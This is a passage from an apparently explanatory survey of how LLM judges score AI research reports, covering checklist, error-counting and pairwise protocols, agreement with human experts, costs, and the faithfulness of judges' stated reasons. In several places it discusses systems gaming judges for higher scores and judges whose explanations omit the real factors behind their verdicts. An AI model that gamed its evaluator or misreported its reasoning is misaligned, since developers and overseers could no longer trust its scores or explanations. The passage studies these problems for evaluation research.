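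In another case, a user asked about a new technique, Streamable HTTP, and the report mostly described a different kind of streaming. The judge confused the two and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. These were overall scores, so they don't show that a checklist would have failed. In the chemistry case, a well-written item such as "explains how to choose the field's direction when the orientation is unknown" might have caught the problem, but the report would have passed an item such as "discusses molecular orientation".

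Pairwise comparison rewards anything that makes a report look better than its rival at a glance. A report that passes every item on a checklist gains nothing from further additions, but a comparison has no maximum score, so a system can always try to sound slightly more authoritative than the other one. This gives systems a continuing incentive both to improve their analysis and to exaggerate.

### Using several protocols against each other

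Because these incentives differ, a trick that raises the score on one protocol often lowers it on another. Report B scores 100 for coverage and 60 for consistency, an average of 80. Deleting the chapters would raise consistency to 90, but if they also contained four of the eight required items, coverage would fall to 50 and the average to 70. If they contained only two, the average would rise to 82.5. Combining protocols therefore makes gaming harder, by an amount that depends on the weights. It gives little protection against biases that the protocols share, such as a judge's preference for English.

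Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a small research system with a mixed reward:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The rubric part of the reward is a weighted average of ratings from 0 to 4 on about seven criteria per task. The citation part includes a check of each claim, and a claim that needs a citation but lacks one gets no credit. The search part stops increasing after six uses of a search tool. A report that met none of the task's criteria could still earn up to half of the reward, which seems generous.

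The criteria come from documents that a program collected before writing the task, and the judge sees supporting evidence for the factual ones. To test whether this helps catch false statements, Zhu and colleagues changed three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each of 750 reports. The judge failed to score the original higher in about 6% of cases, compared with 13% when a model had written the criteria after searching for information on the task. A fluent false statement can therefore still satisfy a rubric, but less often if the judge has the evidence.

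A system can also learn the quirks of the judge that trains it. As a check, three people compared 30 of the system's reports with reports by DR Tulu-8B, a similar system, without knowing which was which. The majority verdicts were:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Citations | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The overall lead could easily be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good, a given system would win at least 12 of the 20 decided pairs about a quarter of the time. Still, the result fits the automatic benchmarks, where the two systems averaged 68.3 and 68.2, and it provides no evidence that the new system had merely learned to raise its judge's scores without writing better reports. But DR Tulu's developers had also trained it on rubric rewards. If such training leads systems to cover every item thinly, both systems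 would have that fault and the comparison would not reveal it. Detecting it would require people to compare a system's reports from before and after rubric training.

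## What agreement with human raters means and how high it is

Published agreement rates for LLM judges of research reports range from about 50% to 100%, and much of this range comes from what the evaluators asked people to do. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, showed people a judge's scores along with its reasons, and the people called 97.5% of the judgments reasonable. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank reports without seeing any scores, and a judge matched them on 51.6% of report pairs. It would be a mistake to conclude that Shi and colleagues had the better judge, because the two figures answer different questions:

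| What people did | What the figure measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled the same items on their own | Whether the judge gives the same label | 75% of citations (Hwang and colleagues) |
| Read the judge's verdict and reasons | Whether people find the verdict acceptable | 97.5% of judgments (Shi and colleagues) |
| Checked errors that the judge had listed | Whether the listed errors are real | 82% of contradictions (DeepEval) |
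| Chose the better of two reports | Whether the judge prefers the same report | 86.25% of pairs (CompareDR) |
| Ranked reports from several systems | Whether the judge puts the systems in the same order | Kendall's τ of 0.40 (Hwang and colleagues) |

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose one system writes the better report on every task, but the judge picks that report only 60% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, there is still a 97% chance that it will pick the better system's report on most of 100 tasks. A developer can therefore rely on this judge to rank the two systems, but not to choose which of two reports to send to a client.

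### Approval of a verdict already seen

Shi and colleagues built DualGraph, a research system, and scored its reports with the RACE method from *DeepResearch Bench*. To check the judge, they took five DualGraph reports and five by OpenAI's system, which the judge had scored on 254 criteria in total. Five annotators with research experience read the reports without knowing which system had written them, and marked each of the judge's scores, with its reasoning, as reasonable or unreasonable. Of the 1,270 marks, 1,238 were "reasonable", and all five annotators accepted the judgment on 225 of the 254 criteria (88.6%).

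Figures like this are high partly because an annotator can find more than one score reasonable. Suppose an annotator would have given report A an 8 for depth and report B a 6, and the judge gave A a 6 and B an 8. The annotator might accept both of the judge's scores, and the judge would then count as agreeing on both reports even though it ranked them in the opposite order. Accepting a score is also easier than rejecting it, because an annotator who objects has to find a fault in the judge's reasoning.

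Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider their disagreements with a judge. From 20 reports with strong disagreement, they showed the experts 151 passages that either the expert or the judge, but not both, had found irrelevant, along with any reasons the judge had given. The experts kept their own answer 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. If an expert and a judge independently agreed on 60% of passages, and the expert then kept their own answer in 16% of the disagreements, the approval rate would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.16, or about 94%.

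Some of those experts probably switched because they had missed something the judge detected, so approval after the fact has some value. But it also includes cases where the expert was merely persuaded, and a developer can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

The objections in the DualGraph study are also hard to interpret. Annotators raised 32 objections on 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one annotator out of five objected. Shi and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, 0.95 by Gwet's AC1. When nearly all labels are the same, the expected chance agreement is low under AC1 but high under kappa, and the same counts give a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.07. The annotators agreed that the judge was usually reasonable, but they hardly ever objected to the same judgments.

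DeepEval's human study has a milder version of the same problem, since several of its published figures count which judge's verdict the expert preferred.

### The same judge on systems, reports and criteria

Hwang and colleagues examined the judge of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report alone on four criteria and averages the results:

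- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Five experts, four of them with PhDs, read sets of three reports on the same question, drawn from six systems. They gave each set a gold, a silver and a bronze medal, with ties allowed, which took 45–50 minutes. Two experts ranked every set, and the 200 sets gave 600 pairs of reports. The table compares the judge with the experts, first on all the data and then only where the experts agreed with each other:

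| | All data | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on a pair of reports | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Order of reports on one question (τ) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Order of the six systems (τ) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Order of the systems without Elicit (τ) | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, so the judge came close to the human level. Both figures look low partly because there were three possible answers, so it counted as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other saw a slight difference. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit for such cases would raise the experts' agreement to 82.9%, but this can't be right, since half credit for all the remaining 45% would add only 22.5 points. Full credit would fit the figure, in which case the experts chose opposite winners on only about 17% of pairs and half credit would give about 69%.

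The judge ranked the system Elicit second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format and suspect this made Elicit's reports harder to read. They may be right, but dropping the system the judge misranked most is bound to improve the result. The figure that includes Elicit, 0.40, is fairer for a developer who can't know in advance which system the judge will misrank.

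Agreement also depended heavily on which systems were compared. The judge agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs when the comparison included only one strong and one weak system, but on 43.4% when it included only the two best systems. Developers usually compare systems that are close in quality, where the judge does worst. An agreement figure such as CompareDR's 86.25% therefore needs a description of how far apart the systems were in quality.

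Using another judge made little difference. Hwang and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and agreement on pairs stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Asking people the same question as the judge

An expert's overall preference is a poor test of a judge's score for one criterion. A report can cover every necessary point and still lose because its citations are bad. Hwang and colleagues therefore also had experts assess the individual criteria. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims of their choice. These assessments and the overall ranking together took 90 minutes per set of three reports.

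They did this with two groups of questions. Four experts each chose five benchmark questions close to their own field ("near experts", 60 pairs of reports). All five also wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately ("deep experts", 75 pairs). The table shows how often the judge's score led to the same verdict on a pair as the experts' overall preference, and how often it led to the same verdict as their assessment of the same criterion:

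| Judge's score | Overall preference, near / deep | Same criterion, near / deep |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% / 25.3% | 58.3% / 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% / 22.7% | 43.3% / 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% / 49.3% | 50.0% / 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% / 49.3% | 63.3% / 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% / 57.3% | 66.7% / 58.7% |

Agreement between the judge and the experts on answer recall more than doubled when the experts answered the same question as the judge. A developer who had only the experts' overall preferences would have thought the judge's recall score was useless.

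Citation precision didn't improve, partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge on whether the sources fully supported the claim in 69% of cases, and on 75% of individual citations. In most disagreements, the judge was more lenient. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because guessing produces more agreement on yes-or-no questions like these than on a choice that allows ties.

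Hwang and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that the judge resembles near experts more than deep experts. The difference on the average score is 8 points, which is within the margin of error for 60 and 75 pairs, and the two groups differed in their questions and in one of the systems.

The finding that experts value different things seems more reliable. One expert's preferences followed their own assessments of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on citation recall. Two experts can therefore agree on how two reports rate on every quality and still prefer different ones.

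Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to test how a judge ranks systems. To test a criterion, evaluators should give human raters instructions that match the judge's. They should also report who the experts were, which systems they compared and where raters disagreed. Deep experts are the right raters for specialist content, but near experts may be better if the judge is meant to stand in for an ordinary reader.

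### How high can agreement go?

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. In the human study for *DeepResearch Bench*, three experts scored each of 200 reports, and they agreed with each other 68.44% of the time. The RACE judge agreed with human preferences on 71.3% of report pairs. These figures don't show that the judge did better than the experts, or that 68.44% is the most a judge can achieve.

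Suppose there is a correct verdict on each pair and each expert finds it with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, two experts agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.6844 when q is about 0.80. A perfect judge would then agree with a single expert 80% of the time and with the majority of three experts 90% of the time, because a majority makes fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, a judge with 71.3% agreement is right on about 85% of pairs if it was compared with single experts, but on only 77% if it was compared with the majority. So the judge could be better or worse than one expert, depending on how the evaluators combined the human answers.

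Shared mistakes raise agreement between experts without making them more accurate. On questions of taste, there may be no correct verdict, and in that case a developer can only decide whose taste the judge should follow.

Human disagreement doesn't explain every low figure. In *LFQA-E*, a 2026 benchmark by Fan, Ling and colleagues, people and automatic judges compare paragraph-length answers using a reference answer. People with doctorates reached 79.9% accuracy, while o1-mini, the best judge in the main comparison, reached 60.9%. The judges rarely recognised ties, and even GPT-4o, the best at this, found only 9.2% of them in English and 14.6% in Chinese. All these judges are old by now, but CompareDR's much newer judge had the same weakness.

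### Accuracy on six sets of long documents

LongJudgeBench is the broadest test of judges on long documents. Chen and colleagues tested eight judge configurations on six datasets with human judgments. Six of the configurations were different models, and the other two were Qwen3-32B with and without thinking. Each received a plain prompt, a rubric, a reference document, or both a rubric and a reference, though one dataset had no suitable references. The average accuracy was 56.4%.

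Chen and colleagues describe this as only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, but that comparison is too harsh for the datasets that use ratings, because a pair counts as wrong when a judge gives two reports the same score and people don't. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini got only 38.3% of the pairs from *DeepResearch Bench* right, but its scores still correlated positively with the human scores (Spearman 0.28), so it probably produced many ties.

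The next table shows the effect of adding a rubric, averaged over the eight configurations. The survey dataset appears twice because people ranked structure and content separately:

| Documents | Human judgment | Plain prompt | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports | Ratings | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Research reports with layout and figures | Ratings | 41.8% | 47.9% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | Ranking of four | 54.5% | 61.8% |
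| Scientific surveys, content | Ranking of four | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Creative writing | Comparison | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Medical reviews, insight | Comparison | 51.6% | 47.6% |
| Long chains of reasoning | Correct or incorrect | 54.9% | 54.7% |

On the Chinese research reports, every judge became more accurate with the rubric. Some of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, but the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.49, so the rubric also improved the judges' ranking of the reports.

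Every judge became less accurate on survey content and medical insight after receiving the rubric. On survey content, GPT-5.2 went from almost no correlation with the human rankings (−0.07) to a clearly negative one (−0.34). This may be because the rubric lists what to look for but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognise it. A judge that can't distinguish an important medical finding from a trivial one may give credit to any passage that sounds like a finding.

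These results can't show which protocol is best, because Chen and colleagues kept each dataset's original protocol and never tried two protocols on the same documents. Comparing protocols across datasets would be misleading, because accuracy can differ widely even when the protocol is the same. The two sets of research reports both use ratings, but average accuracy over all the prompts was 64.6% on one and 44.6% on the other.

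### Do judges agree more on narrow questions?

Supporters of fine criteria expect judges to agree more about a single quality than about which text is better overall. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile* with 50,013 pairs of responses, mostly from chatbots. They asked 21 LLM judges which response was better overall, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as depth, clarity or humour. The judges answered each attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order.

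The table shows how often two judges agreed, averaged over 19 of them (the other two had severe position bias). A stable answer is one that a judge gave in both orders:

| Attribute answers counted | Overall preference | Attributes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 selected attributes, stable answers | 77.1% | 93.7% | +16.6 |
| All 87 attributes, stable answers | 77.1% | 90.7% | +13.6 |
| 20 selected attributes, one order only | 76.7% | 81.0% | +4.3 |
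| All 87 attributes, one order only | 76.7% | 76.5% | −0.2 |

Cao and colleagues selected the 20 attributes on which individual judges most often gave definite and consistent answers. They didn't select for agreement between judges, so the choice was fair. The filter for stable answers is a bigger problem. Both judges had a stable answer in only about 30% of cases, which were probably the easier ones, while the overall preferences weren't filtered because judges gave them only once. Without the filter, agreement is no higher on the full list of attributes than on overall preferences, and the advantage for the selected attributes shrinks to 4.3 points. If the lack of a stable answer counts as an answer, judges agree slightly less on attributes (kappa 0.425) than on overall preferences (0.491).

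Agreement also depends on the attribute being judged. When two judges preferred different responses, they still gave the same stable answer about which had more depth 91.8% of the time. They did so 64.3% of the time for factual accuracy and 60.3% for internal consistency, the lowest of any attribute. This fits DeepEval's choice to compare reports on depth but count contradictions one by one. However, the judges agreed even more about which response was wordier (96.2%), so they may partly have been using length as a sign of depth. LLM judges can also agree with each other and still all make the same mistake.

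Cao and colleagues also ran a small human study, in which seven people agreed on 62.1% of overall preferences and 92.3% of attribute questions. The researchers picked most of the 23 pairs because LLM judges disagreed about them, and asked about only two or three attributes per pair, so the gap may be much smaller on ordinary texts.

Judges can also disagree on the overall verdict because they weight the same qualities differently, as Hwang and colleagues' experts did. When two judges in Cao and colleagues' study had stable answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still preferred different responses 14.5% of the time. Learning new attribute weights from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer who needs an overall verdict may therefore do better to collect a separate judgment on each quality and set the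 weights explicitly than to leave the weighting to the judge.

Making a criterion narrower doesn't guarantee agreement. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the judge agreed with experts less on most single criteria than on the average of all four, because averaging partly cancels out mistakes on different criteria. Agreement was higher when the question also specified what to look at and what counted as a yes, such as whether a particular citation supports a particular claim. A vague question about a narrow criterion can be as hard to answer as a broad one. For a coarse criterion such as depth, judges may agree well with each other when they compare two documents, but only human comparisons on depth can show whether they are right.

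A developer can test either kind by having two people independently answer the judge's exact question before they see its verdict. The sample has to be fairly large, because if the judge and a person agree on 75 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 66% to 84%.

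## What each protocol costs and what it tells a developer

A separate judgment on every quality costs more than one overall verdict, and how much more depends mainly on the protocol. Suppose n systems each write a report on t tasks, and each task has k criteria. The table gives the number of judgments one LLM judge has to make, with LiveResearchBench's 17 systems and 100 tasks as an example:

| Protocol | Judgments | Example |
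|---|---|---|
| Checklist or anchored rating | n·t·k | 11,900 with seven items per task |
| Error counting | n·t passes per criterion | 1,700 for one criterion |
| Comparing all pairs in both orders | n(n − 1)·t·k | 27,200 for one criterion |
| Comparing with one baseline in both orders | 2(n − 1)·t·k | 3,200 for one criterion |

One model call can return several judgments. DeepEval's coverage prompt contains the whole checklist for a task, so the 11,900 judgments take 1,700 calls. Putting c criteria in each call divides the number of calls by c, but grouping criteria usually made the judges less accurate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

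Calls also differ in size. A comparison prompt contains two reports, so it is about twice as long as a checklist prompt. An error-counting pass can be one call or hundreds, so it can take much more compute than it appears to in the table. Report B on electric vehicles has 16,000 words, or roughly 21,000 tokens. If it makes 200 claims and the judge checks each one in a separate call with the full report in the prompt, the judge processes about 4.2 million tokens. Checking them all in one call takes about 21,000, but the judge will probably miss more errors.

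### What CompareDR spent

Scoring nine systems with CompareDR takes 6,984 judgments for its 776 single-report criteria (776 × 9) and 23,256 for its 323 comparison criteria (323 × 36 × 2), because each comparison criterion is applied to all 36 pairs of systems in both orders. The comparison criteria are 29% of all criteria but account for 77% of the judgments.

Doubling the number of systems to 18 would double the ratings to 13,968 and more than quadruple the comparisons to 98,838. Comparisons would then make up 88% of all judgments.

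Wu and colleagues recorded 688 million tokens for the nine-system evaluation, or about 1.9 million per report. Nine tenths of these were text that the models read. The total includes failed attempts, so it does not show how many tokens one clean run would use. It also leaves out 1,422 requests without usage data, search fees and the cost of writing the reports, so it does not cover the full cost.

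The simple direct comparison would be far cheaper, and it matched the human reviewer on only two fewer pairs out of 80. Running it on all 1,440 pairs in both orders would take 2,880 calls. If the reports averaged 15,000 tokens, the judge would read about 86 million tokens, an eighth of the recorded total.

Dropping fact-checking could also save tokens. The model that checked claims against web sources used 108 million tokens, or 16% of the total. When Wu and colleagues withheld its findings from the judge, the judge still agreed with the reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs, the same number as before. The checks may still be useful, though, because a reviewer who doesn't open every source can also miss a bad citation.

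### Adding a new system with fewer comparisons

A developer with a new system doesn't necessarily have to compare it with every existing one. Wu and colleagues tested this with judgments they already had for seven systems. They treated each system in turn as the newcomer, kept all the comparisons among the other six, and gave the newcomer only one, two or three randomly chosen opponents per task. They repeated this 100 times for each newcomer and compared its score with the one from the full set of comparisons:

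| Opponents per task | Tokens saved | Average error in total score | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 0.730 points | 90.7% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 0.318 points | 93.1% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 0.194 points | 96.1% |
| 6 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

With two opponents, each new comparison counted three times, so the two together counted as six. Without this weighting, the average error doubled to 0.658 points.

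Two opponents seem enough unless the newcomer's score is very close to an existing system's. Claude and LongCat, whose full scores were 68.3 and 68.8, were the only two of the seven systems that ever got a wrong rank in that row.

Skipping two thirds of the comparisons saved 64.2% of the tokens, and the ratio of tokens saved to comparisons skipped is almost the same in the other rows. Comparisons must therefore account for about 96% of the tokens used to evaluate a newcomer, and its ratings and everything else for about 4%.

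With a fixed number of opponents, the number of comparisons each new system needs no longer rises with the number of existing systems. Using a single baseline also keeps that number fixed, but it separates systems poorly when the baseline is much stronger or weaker than they are. The experiment doesn't show how well sparse comparisons would work from the start, because the six existing systems had already been compared with each other on every task.

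### Hours of human preparation

People also have to write or check the criteria, and the published hours cover different kinds of work:

| Benchmark | Human work | Tasks | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveResearchBench | Over 1,500 hours | 100 | The whole benchmark |
| ResearchRubrics | Over 2,800 hours | 101 | The whole benchmark, with 2,593 criteria |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Over 400 hours | 132 | Expert review of 9,430 criteria |

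The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives the figure for DeepResearch Bench II, which works out to about two and a half minutes per criterion, compared with more than an hour in ResearchRubrics. But the DeepResearch Bench II experts only reviewed criteria that a program had extracted from articles, whereas people wrote all the ResearchRubrics criteria.

This work doesn't grow with the number of systems. Wang and colleagues graded 1,700 reports, so 1,500 hours comes to about 53 minutes per report, and each additional system lowers that average. A developer who wants to grade one report on one question can't spread the work over many reports, and may find it quicker to read the report.

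Error counting needs less preparation because DeepEval uses the same consistency prompt for every task. DeepEval also uses one prompt across tasks for its depth comparison. But comparisons don't always save preparation, since CompareDR's criteria are specific to each task. Three people reviewed all of CompareDR's candidate criteria and agreed unanimously on whether to keep, revise or remove them 93% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't record how long the review took.

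### Checking citations page by page

Citation checking uses many tokens because the judge has to read the sources as well as the report. Suppose report B has 200 claims, each citing one of 50 web pages, and the pages average 5,000 tokens. If the judge checks each claim separately, it fetches a page 200 times and reads a million tokens. If it groups the claims by link, as DeepEval does, it reads each page once, for a total of 250,000 tokens.

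DeepEval's early stop for irrelevant pages saves a little more. If ten of the 50 pages are irrelevant and the first 300 tokens of each are enough to show this, the total falls to 203,000 tokens. Most of the saving in this example comes from grouping claims by page, which wouldn't help with a report that cites a different page for every claim. Stopping early may also miss a supporting figure further down a page with an unpromising introduction.

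Grouping claims by the page they cite reduces how much the judge has to read, but it still has to decide whether the page supports each claim. FACT, the citation check in *DeepResearch Bench*, reduces the number of these decisions by removing duplicate claims that cite the same page. It also uses a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to extract and check the claims.

### From a result to a fix

Suppose that report A's two failed checklist items are the comparison across regions and the makers' response to competition. Suppose also that the judge prefers A on depth because it explains how gaps in the charging network hold back sales, while B only lists the gaps. The three protocols then suggest different fixes:

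| Result | Fix for report A | Fix for report B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requirements | Add the two missing topics | None |
| Quoted contradictions | Resolve three | Resolve eight |
| Preference on depth, with reasons | None | Explain how the obstacles affect sales |

A failed requirement is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the developer where the system went wrong. The system may never have looked for regional data, or it may have found the data and left them out. Checking the system's plan as well as its report can help. LongCat-DeepResearch reports scores for both. Merging three plans instead of using one raised the plan's coverage from 53.8% to 60.5% and the report's score from 81.7 to 85.1. A round of criticism and revision then raised the plan's coverage to 63.1% but lowered the report's score to 84.3, so a developer who checked only the plans would have thought the extra round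 helped.

An editor can go straight from a quoted contradiction to the two conflicting growth rates, but someone still has to find out which is right. A fact check can do this. For a CompareDR task on removing alcohol from wine, Gemini's report described one type of equipment but cited a study of a different process. The fact check identified the passage and the mismatch, and the judge lowered the report's evidence rating from 4 to 3. Other checks made mistakes, such as treating an inaccessible source as a reason to lower the score, so a developer should open the source before changing anything.

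B's author learns from the comparison that B needs more causal explanation, but not how much would be enough. Comparing B with a different report might also produce different reasons for the judge's preference. DeepEval's judge also lists each report's major flaws, which narrows down what needs fixing.

To improve a system rather than one report, developers need to look for patterns across many tasks. Sharma and colleagues sorted failed items by type and found that, for all three of their systems, the largest group was requirements the task implied but didn't state, such as mentioning the side effects of a medical treatment. They also separated mandatory items from optional ones, which helps show whether a system that scores 60% lacks essentials or only refinements.

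Different protocols can also test different parts of a system. When LongCat's developers simplified the planning stage, scores on two sets of criteria fell by 4.0 and 4.7 points. Removing the editing stage lowered those scores by only 0.1 and 1.1 points, but editing is meant to improve readability, which the criteria barely measure. The developers therefore had a judge compare edited reports with the unedited drafts on a scale where 50 means equal. The original editor scored 50.0, and three rounds with a more thorough editor scored 54.0. The gain is small and comes from a development sample, but it was a reason to change the editor that the developers would not have found from the criteria alone.

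### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In checklist scoring and error counting, a program calculates the score from the judge's individual findings, so a developer knows exactly why A lost 25 points for coverage and can check both failed items by reading the report. When the judge explains a preference, the explanation may leave out something that decided the verdict. In DeepEval's depth comparison, the sub-scores determine the winner, but the judge may have chosen them to fit a general impression.

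Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, looked for such hidden influences by adding false labels to pairs of short texts. In one test, they dated one text 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. On answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950, but never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either.

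Two other judges, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. All six judges in the study were older models. The prompt asked only for a concise reason, which may explain some of the omissions. A developer who relied on the judges' reasons to detect bias would still have missed most of it.

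A judge's stated reason can also include a feature that didn't affect its verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined how judges explained their verdicts on answers with and without citations. Judges that preferred a cited answer often called it easier to verify, but GPT-5.5 could mention citations even when it declared a tie.

Making the judge collect evidence first seems to help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. Most pairs had the same content in different words. In the evidence-first method, the judge writes notes with exact quotations on each criterion, then scores the summaries using only those notes. The researchers showed the judges false labels for who or what had written each summary, and then the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76–85% of the time, compared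 with 5–22% for judges using the evidence-first method.

Judges asked to consider each criterion without first fixing the evidence didn't show this benefit. They changed their verdicts 76–82% of the time, and redundant text in a summary swayed them more than it swayed judges that gave a direct verdict. The evidence-first judges declared ties on 82–94% of the equal pairs, which was correct there but could hide small differences between real reports.

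This result may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that judges did best when they gave the verdict before the critique. Those critiques were free-form, and mistakes in them are harder to catch than mistakes in exact quotations.

Feedback can be useful even if it doesn't describe the true cause of a verdict. Zhang and colleagues had a judge identify one to three weaknesses in an answer and write advice on fixing them. After one revision, the average score from a separate grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The answers were much shorter than research reports. Zhang and colleagues compared the revised answers with the unrevised ones, so part of the gain may have come from a second attempt rather than the feedback.

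A true statement about a weakness can still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had denied a request, and tested whether changing the facts named in each explanation would reverse the decision. Three LLM judges rated the reasons as correct in 84–89% of the explanations, but their ratings predicted which explanations would lead to a reversal little better than guessing.

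A developer can run the same kind of test on a research report. B's author could add the missing causal explanation, leave everything else unchanged, and have the judge compare the reports again. If the judge now prefers B, the developer should also try adding a passage of the same length that explains nothing, because the added length alone may have changed the verdict.
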